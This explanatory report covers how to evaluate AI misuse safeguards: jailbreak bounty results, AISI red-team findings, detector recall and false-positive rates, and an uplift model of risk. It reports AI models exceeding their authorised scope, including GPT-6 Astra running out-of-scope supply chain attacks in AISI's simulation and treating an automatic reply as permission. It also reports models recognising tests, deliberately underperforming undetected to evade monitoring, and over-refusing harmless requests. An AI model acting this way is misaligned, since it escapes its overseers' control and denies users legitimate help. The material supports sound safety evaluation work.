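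Records can also overstate how hard people tried to break the safeguards, because some bounty participants may use their access for unrelated work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a defence against universal jailbreaks, therefore counts queries only from participants for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries. This removes such users, but it could also remove a tester so skilled that the classifiers rarely refuse their queries, so evaluators should check the excluded accounts for successful attacks.

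### Why a non-refusal is not a success

A model can agree to help with a request and then give an answer that is vague, wrong or available in any textbook. The simplest way to score a red-team test, counting how often the model doesn't refuse, would count these answers the same as usable ones. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, because they don't test whether a person could use it. Practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether to call an answer harmful because the model had engaged with the request, or only if the information was accurate and usable.

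Clymer and colleagues score answers from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the unguarded model, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the guarded model refuses 40 of a tester's 100 requests, and graders give 40 of its answers a score of 0.1, 15 a score of 0.6 and five a score of 0.9. The tester has 60 successes if every answer counts, 20 if an answer must be at least half as good as the unguarded model's, and five if it must be nearly as good. Under the middle rule, the tester just reaches the 20 useful answers in the hypothetical requirement. The developer therefore has to fix the cut-off before the test.

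In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers first collected answers to eight target questions from models without safeguards to establish how much detail to expect for each. They then counted a tester's answer as a success if it earned at least 50% of the unguarded model's score.

Counting refusals can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. The model may refuse an openly harmful question but give the same information when asked in a way that looks harmless. A count of refusals would record this as a success, but a grader who checks the answers for that information would find the failure.

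A score relative to the unguarded model measures how much of the model's ability the safeguards remove, but not how dangerous the remaining help is. With half its ability removed, a much stronger model may still give an attacker enough help, even if a weak model would not. Comparisons between generations of models therefore need capability results alongside these scores.

Another AI model often grades the answers because specialists are expensive. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent grading of harmfulness makes safety claims harder to interpret and compare. A sensible precaution is to have specialists regrade a sample, concentrating on answers near the cut-off, without seeing the automated scores. One participant in the study of practitioners first read answers by hand to find patterns, then wrote instructions for an AI grader.

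The evaluator also has to decide how much feedback testers get. A real novice who receives a wrong answer may lose weeks before noticing. Clymer and colleagues consider three rules:

- Testers don't know the correct answer and lose a lot of credit for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic rule, but it works only if they really don't know the answer.
- Testers don't know the correct answer but can submit as often as once every five minutes without penalty and see their score each time. The example safety case uses this rule.
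- Testers know the correct answer from the start and have to get the model to produce it. This is the most conservative rule, and it suits long programmes in which testers meet the same requests again.

### When to test parts separately

UK AISI notes that testing all safeguards at once is often difficult. The main test in the example safety case therefore does not ban testers, but adds hours to a tester's recorded time whenever the system would have banned their account. This still gives testers a reason to avoid bans, and makes the results vary less by chance than real bans would.

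A second red team sets the number of hours by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts then adjust that number to account for illegal methods. The developer has to repeat this second test only when the identity checks change.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester in the main test gets the 20 useful answers in 160 hours and would have lost ten accounts. The second team needs five hours to replace an account, which adds 50 hours and brings the total to 210, so the safeguards meet the 200-hour requirement. But if the experts judge that a criminal could replace an account in three hours, the total falls to 190 and the safeguards fail. The verdict then depends on an estimate that nobody can legally test, and the evaluator should report both totals with the verdict.

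A red-team test can also miss the effect of repairs. In normal use, a novice with a universal jailbreak might benefit from only a few answers a day before the developer repairs the fault, but a tester with the same jailbreak could go through the whole list in an afternoon. The test in the example safety case therefore also triggers a repair after a few successful answers. If testers find jailbreaks too rarely to show how well repairs work, the developer can give variations of one jailbreak to several testers and see how far each gets.

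The calculation for account bans also assumes that the tenth account costs as much to replace as the first. Later accounts might cost more if repeated applications arouse suspicion, or less if the attacker finds a cheap supplier. A short test with real bans and a few testers could check this assumption. Any claim about what customers can obtain needs at least some testing of the whole system.

For the jailbreak results in its system card, OpenAI tested the main model without its production safeguards, and it acknowledges that this measures only one layer. The results therefore don't show how well its classifiers work. In the fixed part of the test, Astra's lead over earlier models may also partly reflect the choice of prompts, because automated attackers wrote them specifically to defeat those models. OpenAI says it expected the earlier models to refuse less often for this reason.

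### What AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra measured

A red-team result applies to the configuration that was tested, and readers who don't know that configuration can badly misunderstand the result. On September 28, 2026, UK AISI reported on simulated security tests in which it told AI models which targets they could attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

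The 29.2% figure measures how the model itself behaved in the simulation. It is not the failure rate of OpenAI's safeguards, because AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers designed to block this activity, and no attacker was trying to get past them. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and Astra acting without authorisation, and AISI tested the second.

The result doesn't show that the safeguards would have stopped the attacks either. If the classifiers blocked nine in ten of them (a hypothetical figure), about 2.9% of Astra's runs would still end in an attack, compared with 0.6% of Sol's. To find the real blocking rate, AISI would have to repeat the test with the classifiers on.

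OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its own test of whether models would exceed their authorised scope when facing difficult or impossible tasks. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be correct, because the tasks were different. But in its sentence comparing the models, OpenAI says that production safeguards were off for Sol without saying whether they were also off for Astra.

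Smaller details of the set-up can also affect the result. In AISI's simulation, Astra often requested approval before it attacked. An automatic reply left the decision to Astra, which sometimes treated the reply as permission. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

A report should name the model version, the test dates, the product and access tier, the active safeguards, the instructions, and the tools and reasoning settings. SecureBio, for instance, discloses the tools, settings and supporting software it used. For tests of misuse, a report should also give the status of the testers' accounts. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a tester with a flagged account may face stricter safeguards than an attacker with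 a new one.

The evaluator may also be wrong about its own set-up. In December, AISI published results from a test in which Astra and a newer version of it, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a network error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI disclosed the error and noted that it had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker.

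### Faults and their signs

Some faults make a test look more successful than it was, so the evaluator has to look for them deliberately.

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fitted its repairs to the testers' attempts | The original testers now fail, but newcomers still succeed | Bring in new testers after each round of repairs |
| The scope left out agents or long conversations | The developer sells products or features that the report doesn't list | Compare the tested configurations with everything on sale |
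| The developer changed a safeguard after the test | The version or date in the report doesn't match the released system | Repeat a sample of the test on the live product |
| The model behaves differently under test | It mentions being tested, or its behaviour changes when the set-up becomes more realistic | Vary the realism and compare the results |
| The testers stopped trying | They record hours but make few attempts | Review activity for each tester and change the pay |

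A developer should repair the failures that testers find, and OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work on Astra. But resisting old jailbreaks doesn't show how well the model would resist new ones. OpenAI therefore took half of its fixed set of prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data. A much better result on the other half would suggest that the model had learned to recognise particular attackers. OpenAI chose both sets of attackers, though, so new attackers from outside the company would provide a stronger check.

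A test's scope can become outdated when the developer puts the same model into a new product. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and on September 29 it added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A test limited to the chat service would not cover what these agents might do for a malicious user. Long conversations also need their own tests. OpenAI observes that in cases of self-harm and violence, harmful intent can become clear only from the conversation as a whole.

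A test result can overstate or understate the current protection if the developer changes the safeguard afterward. A developer might loosen a classifier because customers complain about refusals, and the old result would then overstate the protection. If the developer instead announces a repair after a bad result, the old result may be too pessimistic, but there is no evidence that the repair works until someone tests it.

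The hardest flaw to detect in a red-team test is that the model recognises it as a test. AISI considered this the main limitation of its Astra simulations. A model that suspects a test might refuse more than usual and make the safeguards look stronger than they are, or it might help freely because it thinks no real harm can follow. The signs of a test are hard to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the organisation's name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

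Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can check it for signs that the model suspects a test. OpenAI measures how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. But OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, an evaluator can't conclude that the model believed the situation was real.

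## Reading red-team and classifier results

Two results from 2026 seem to show a large gap between companies. In January, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the company's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In April, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work.

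These figures measure different things. Anthropic's test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while AISI's concerned cyber attacks. The 1,700 hours are the combined time of all participants, including those who found nothing, but the six hours are the time one successful attack took. For its headline result, Anthropic also counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight test questions in detail.

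### What the usual numbers measure

| Number | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to a first universal jailbreak | Working time before someone finds a method that covers a wide class of requests | An average over successes leaves out everyone who gave up |
| Success per attempt | The share of attempts that get past the safeguards | An attacker can reuse the one attempt that worked |
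| Recall | The share of harmful cases that a detector catches | It depends on which cases the tester chose |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags | A low average can hide a heavy burden on one profession |
| Ability retained | The model's score under a jailbreak, as a share of the unguarded model's score | Lucky guesses can inflate it |

Suppose ten testers attack a system. One succeeds after 20 hours, another succeeds after 40, and the other eight give up after 100 hours each. The average discovery time, which counts only the two successes, is 30 hours, but the group spent 430 hours per success. Readers need both figures, because the first is a better guide to how long a talented attacker needs and the second to how long a large, mixed group would spend.

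The success rate per attempt has a similar weakness. If 99 of 100 attacks fail, an attacker who finds the one that works can keep using it until the developer fixes the fault. A low rate means a longer search, but what the attacker gets afterwards depends on how many kinds of request the attack works for and how good the answers are.

The quality of jailbroken models' answers varies a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Measured from that baseline, the model retained about 49% of its ability under the first jailbreak and 15% under the second. Dividing by the original score without subtracting the baseline would give 66% and 44%.

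Other jailbreaks barely reduce the model's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much each jailbreak reduces performance rather than assume the reduction is large.

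### AISI's record

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to break safeguards rose sharply in one area, biological misuse. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes such improvements to additional layers of safeguards and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

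The comparison shows that developers can make jailbreaking much harder for an expert, but two systems don't establish a trend. Some of the 40-fold difference comes from the low starting point. Blocking a well-known attack can raise the time needed from minutes to hours without making new attacks any harder to devise. It still helps against novices, who are more likely to copy a method than to invent one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something like the second jailbreak. It also warns that its measure for this comparison, how often the model complies, may not indicate risk.

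AISI's later results on cyber misuse appear in OpenAI's system cards. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it can't replace verification by AISI.

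AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, with AISI reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI fixing them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without lowering its scores on public cyber benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

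While they worked, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts. Real attackers lack this access, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more time than the testers did. OpenAI doesn't mention such access in its account of the GPT-5.5 test, so we can't tell from the two results whether the safeguards became stronger or weaker between April and July. The results do show that experts with good access could still find a universal cyber jailbreak in about a working day.

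OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month with similar access. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but AISI expects further jailbreaks, so these testers may have missed some vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's 1,700 hours

In January 2026, Anthropic described a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange by looking at the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious ones to a more capable classifier. Participants in a bounty programme, who could earn up to $35,000, looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons.

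Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. None found a method that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model. After 30 hours, one participant did find a method that got answers to at least six of the eight, which Anthropic calls a high-risk vulnerability. The paper also quotes a broader definition from earlier research, under which a universal jailbreak only has to work consistently on most of the questions in an area. The 30-hour method seems to meet that definition, so the headline result depends on a strict reading of "universal".

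The paper compares this system with three others that Anthropic tested in much the same way.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
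| The newest system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The newest system has the lowest rate, but it also had the fewest attempts. If it were no better than the oldest system in the table, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. They would find an average of 1.1 methods that answered all eight questions, and none about 32% of the time. The counts alone are weak evidence that the newest system is better than the oldest.

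The test conditions make the evidence somewhat stronger. For the two later systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria and increased the rewards for broad jailbreaks, so each attempt was probably more dangerous. It also replaced four of the eight questions, so the results can't be compared exactly.

The two figures for hours also need to be compared with care because they were estimated differently. Anthropic estimated the 1,736 hours from records of when people used the system, in five-minute blocks, while the 30 hours are the successful tester's own estimate. The tester's figure could include time spent planning away from the system, which Anthropic's would not.

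### What no success in 1,700 hours can establish

When testers find no universal jailbreaks in *T* hours, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of roughly 3/*T* on the hourly rate at which they would find them. The rule assumes that testers find jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*T*, testers would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

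Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/1,700, or about one per 567 hours. At that rate, another 10,000 hours of similar effort would produce about 18. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, so the bound for that category is looser. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which gives a bound of roughly one per 366 hours.

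The rule assumes that every hour of testing has the same chance of success, regardless of who is testing or what they have already tried. But testers learn as they go, so many short efforts aren't equivalent to one long one. If most testers stop early, the bound understates the risk from an attacker who keeps going.

Testers also share ideas. If 20 people follow the same unpromising approach, together they search little more than one person would. But once somebody finds a working jailbreak, others can copy it without putting in any hours of their own, so many more people could have a jailbreak than discovered one.

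Differences in skill can matter even more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,600 of the 1,700 hours came from people who would never have succeeded and 100 came from experts. The evidence about experts is then 100 hours without success, and the upper bound on their rate is one jailbreak per 33 hours. The results can also overstate the risk from novices, since bounty participants may be much better at jailbreaking than the novice in a developer's threat model.

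Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against Anthropic's third system without finding a method that answered all eight questions. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound on the success rate of about one per 190,000 attempts. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound applied to the bounty participants and the way they worked, so a developer worried about well-equipped experts needed a different test.

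The rule is still useful for checking claims of safety, because it gives the most that a given number of hours of testing could establish under ideal conditions. If a developer reports no successes in 50 hours, the test has at best ruled out success rates above about one per 17 hours.

### Fixed tests and people who adapt

A person whose attack fails can look at the refusal, work out what caused it and try something else, which a fixed test set can't do. The set also becomes easier to pass over time, because developers fix the weaknesses it exposes and train later models on similar attacks.

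Using the best jailbreak from its automated search, OpenAI at first got GPT-5.6 to solve 10% of the tasks in the cyber benchmark with the safeguards on. After OpenAI added further protections, the model solved none with the same jailbreak. This is good evidence that the new protections stop that jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether they would stop a modified version. The search had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, yet AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for the model in every round of testing.

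The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that the final GPT-5.5 safeguards blocked the biological jailbreaks from its red-team campaigns. Expert testers had obtained harmful answers from the model itself, and OpenAI used these failures to check that the other safeguards would catch them.

Scores on fixed test sets can still reveal real progress. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than earlier models against automated attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages. OpenAI had not trained Astra on these attackers, which were quite different from those it did use, so the improvement probably isn't just memorisation. But the attackers came from OpenAI's internal exercises, so these results don't replace tests by outsiders.

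Anthropic took a similar precaution with a collection of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, using only people whose attempts had never been used to train its classifiers. About 1.4% of attacks in this collection got past the best version of its low-compute internal check. However, the red-teamers had not been working against that check, so they could not search for its particular weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends regular human red-teaming for this reason, warning that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their safeguards to a limited set of cases.

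Benchmarks that send text straight to a classifier also can't detect faults in the software around it. Anthropic found during development and red-teaming that ordinary bugs could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. People can find such bugs by attacking the complete system.

### Why a result covers only one harm area

Developers often build a safeguard for one kind of misuse. Anthropic trained the classifiers in its January paper on a set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the 1,700 hours of red-teaming provide no evidence about how well its models resist requests for help with fraud or cyberattacks.

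AISI often found it much easier to discover jailbreaks for other harms than for biological misuse, even in the same model. Protection could also be uneven within an area, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Cyber misuse is especially hard to block because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A company testing its own network, for example, needs to know how someone could break in. AISI notes that areas with fewer harmless uses may be easier to protect, because a developer can block more requests without turning away legitimate users.

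A good result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. AISI compared models' scores on a test of general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. Greater ability can even weaken safeguards, according to AISI, when a model understands a language or code that the weaker system monitoring it does not.

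Results for a hosted service don't carry over to models with open weights, because users can disable the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

### Recall needs a false-positive rate beside it

Recall, like a refusal rate, means little unless the developer also reports errors on harmless requests. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases in its test and 80.6% of the cyber cases, but the table gives no false-positive rate. OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can inconvenience legitimate users. Without a false-positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from better detection rather than a stricter setting.

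The recall figures come from a deliberately difficult test, in which OpenAI combined borderline cases from real use, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The system might catch more of the misuse that is easy to recognise and less of what a determined attacker would send, so the 94.8% is not an estimate of the share of real biological misuse that OpenAI stops.

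The same table gives separate figures for prompts and for the model's answers, which may show how well the two checks work together. For cyber cases, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers. If these were independent checks on the same cases, together they would miss only about 5%, but the overall system missed 19.4%. For biology, independent checks would miss about 1.3%, but the system missed 5.2%. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how the three figures relate, so an evaluator would need to ask before treating this as a finding. If this reading is correct, most of the cyber cases that get past one check also get past the other, so the second check adds very little.

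OpenAI's tests of the models' own refusals in biology do include harmless requests. These tests leave out the separate monitoring system.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 look the same on severe requests, but GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless requests and GPT-5.5 only about 8%. Sol was more helpful than both but slightly less safe. Astra handled nearly all severe requests safely, though it refused twice as many harmless ones as Sol (2.2% against 1.1%). That increase might matter to a scientist, but it is small compared with the improvement in safety.

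The choice of harmless cases matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a trial from December 2025 to January 2026. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so this isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all requests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. To take invented numbers, if one request in 1,000 concerned advanced biology and all the flags fell on those requests, the classifiers would flag half of them, even though the overall rate was still 0.05%.

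The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the newest system's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers. But the older design, as rebuilt for the comparison, flagged only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the newest one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The newest system's clearest advantage is that it uses about one fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that reads requests and answers together.

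Reporting both kinds of error can also reveal progress that a robustness score would miss. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on FrontierBench, a benchmark, fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5, while the model's measured resistance to attack changed little. The classifiers for OpenAI's Sol never trigger on the same benchmark, so even 5% may include avoidable interruptions.

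## Turning evasion cost into an estimate of risk

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how often its classifiers err and how many hours a red team needs to evade its safeguards. It also depends on how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would keep trying and how much the model would help them. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an uplift model, which estimates how much extra harm the safeguarded assistant would cause per year. The developer can then compare this estimate with its risk limit, if it has put numbers on terms such as "low" in its safety framework.

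### The inputs and the formulas

The model has these inputs:

- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the damage from each success.
- *f*(*t*) describes how much time people will spend. It gives the relative likelihood that an attacker invests time *t* before stopping.
- *p*₀(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t* without the assistant, and *p*₁(*t*) is the same chance with the unguarded model.
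- *Q* is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per week with the unguarded model.
- *E*(*r*) is the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

Only *E*(*r*) comes from the red-team test. Specialists in the threat estimate the rest, using capability tests for *p*₁ and *Q*.

Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

> *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

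Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success across everyone who tries:

> *R*₀ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*
>
> *R*₂ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*₂ is the success curve with the guarded assistant. Nobody estimates it directly. The model takes the curve for the unguarded assistant and delays it:

> *p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

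An attacker needs *r*/*Q* weeks to complete *r* requests with the unguarded model. The safeguards add *E*(*r*) to that time, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) later.

The paper's formula for *R*₀ uses the unguarded model's curve, *p*₁, apparently by mistake, since the paper's own definitions require *p*₀. Anyone who uses the formula as printed will calculate the same risk for a world without the assistant as for a world with the unguarded one, so any safeguard would make the assistant appear to reduce harm.

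Trials with human participants could supply the success curves. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They find that existing studies are too small and inconsistent to compare, so for now developers mostly have to rely on expert judgement. They define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. An uplift of four could mean that the chance of success rose from 0.05% to 0.2% or from 20% to 80%, so this ratio can't replace the difference in expected harm.

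### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt some large-scale harm, and each success causes 10,000 units of damage. They work 40-hour weeks and give up after ten weeks on average, though everyone keeps going for more than one week. Each week of work raises a person's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points without AI and by 0.2 points with the unguarded model, which answers ten requests a week.

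Without AI, the average attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 500 units a year. With the unguarded model, the chance of success is 2% and the expected harm is 2,000 units a year, so the uplift is 1,500 units a year.

Suppose an attacker needs four hours to get around the safeguards for each request. The ten requests needed for a week's progress then add 40 hours of evasion to the week's ordinary work, so that progress takes two weeks. In ten weeks, the average attacker makes five weeks' progress and has a 1% chance of success. Expected harm is 1,000 units, and the uplift is 500 units.

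If the developer's limit is an uplift of 300, expected harm can't exceed 800 units, which corresponds to an attacker making four weeks' progress in ten weeks. Unlocking 40 requests must therefore use up the other six weeks, or 240 hours, which is six hours per request.

Now suppose a single 40-hour search finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on every request. The attacker loses one week to the search and makes normal progress for the other nine. The chance of success is 1.8%, expected harm is 1,800 units and the uplift is 1,300 units.

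| Safeguards | Hours to the first answer | Hours of evasion in ten weeks | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 4 hours per request | 4 | 200 | 500 |
| 6 hours per request | 6 | 240 | 300 |
| One 40-hour search | 40 | 40 | 1,300 |

Safeguards that people need to break only once protect far less than those they must break repeatedly. The safeguards that take 40 hours to break once look ten times as strong as those that take four hours each time when measured by the time to the first answer, but they leave more than twice the uplift. To meet the limit of 300 with safeguards that people need to break only once, the developer would need ones that take 240 hours to break, and this assumes that everyone would keep going for more than six weeks.

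AISI measured a 40-fold improvement in biological safeguards, with the time its expert needed to find a jailbreak rising from 10 minutes to just over seven hours. In the example, that improvement would reduce the uplift only from about 1,499 to 1,465 if attackers were as quick as the expert and their jailbreaks kept working.

The earlier hypothetical requirement, 200 hours of evasion work for 20 useful answers, has the same weakness. If each answer takes ten hours, the uplift in the example is about 71. If the attacker spends 200 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then gets every answer without further work, the uplift is 500, assuming every attacker keeps going for more than five weeks. Both systems meet the requirement, and an evaluator can tell them apart only if testers continue past the twentieth answer and the report gives the whole curve of answers against hours.

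Repairs can force an attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks instead of relying on one. If the developer closes each jailbreak after ten answers and finding another takes 40 hours, the attacker again spends an average of four hours per request, and the uplift falls from 1,300 to about 500.

Averages across attackers can also be misleading. If half the attackers spend no time getting past the safeguards and the other half spend eight hours per request, the average is still four hours. But the uplift is about 833, not 500, because the attackers who spend no time contribute so much. This is a reason to keep a separate curve for each tester, as the example safety case does, and to run the calculation on the spread of results instead of the mean.

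### Six assumptions and the direction of their errors

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, without specifying which, but that a developer can make all six conservative. The table shows when each assumption fails and how that affects the estimate if nobody corrects for it.

| Assumption | When it is false | Estimated risk is |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt can succeed only after at least two weeks' work | A few answers are enough to cause the harm | Too low |
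| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | The model attracts people who would not otherwise have tried | Too low |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks or learn from each other | Too low |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes attacks more damaging, or fear of being reported deters people | Too low in the first case, too high in the second |
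| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They skip the best-protected requests or get those answers elsewhere | Too low |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | A universal jailbreak or an automated agent lets them use many more | Too low |

The assumptions that the number of attempts is fixed, that time is the only factor and that requests stay the same are probably false for nearly any threat. Whether the other three hold depends on the case. The two-week minimum, for example, may be reasonable for a project that involves months of laboratory work. Independence matters less than it seems, because linked attempts don't by themselves change the average harm, although they make the worst years worse. The average does rise if sharing a jailbreak improves each attacker's chance of success.

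Other risk models provide some evidence against the assumption that time is the only factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyber attack, estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, their chance of success and the damage. In these estimates, which are modelled rather than observed, AI increased risk through all four factors, and no single factor played the key role across all nine kinds of attack.

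The risk estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) assumes that sufficiently capable AI would double the share of science graduates who try to make a virus in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. If the guarded assistant also doubled the attempts in the worked example, from ten to 20, at four hours per request, expected harm would be 2,000 units. The uplift would then be 1,500, the same as for the unguarded model with attempts held at ten.

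Because the formula assumes that attackers' requests stay unchanged, it can give a negative uplift when safeguards are very strong. At 20 hours per request, the uplift is about −167, which would mean that the assistant had made the world safer. This happens because the hypothetical attacker keeps trying to get past the safeguards long after it would be quicker to work without the assistant. A real attacker would give up on the assistant, so the developer should treat negative results as zero.

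Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per week at an upper bound to keep the estimate conservative, but in their formula a higher number lowers the estimated risk. If the attacker needs more requests to make the same progress, the safeguards can delay the attacker more times. At four hours per request, the uplift in the example is about 833 with five requests a week, 500 with ten and 167 with 20, so whether a developer with a limit of 300 passes could depend on the guess about weekly requests.

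An upper bound is still conservative in the red-team test, because it lets testers get more answers before a repair. In the formula, though, a cautious developer should use the lowest plausible number, or at least show the result for both ends of the range.

### Are guessed numbers better than none?

Clymer and colleagues consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than no model. Murray and colleagues, who argue more fully for using numbers, note that companies usually introduce safeguards when a capability test reaches a certain level. Nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Published numbers also let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult if one calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious".

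In one of the nine cyber models, nine specialists estimated the inputs, discussed their differences and estimated again. They differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no such limit. But no red team can measure attempts or damage, and the uplift model's result is proportional to both. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

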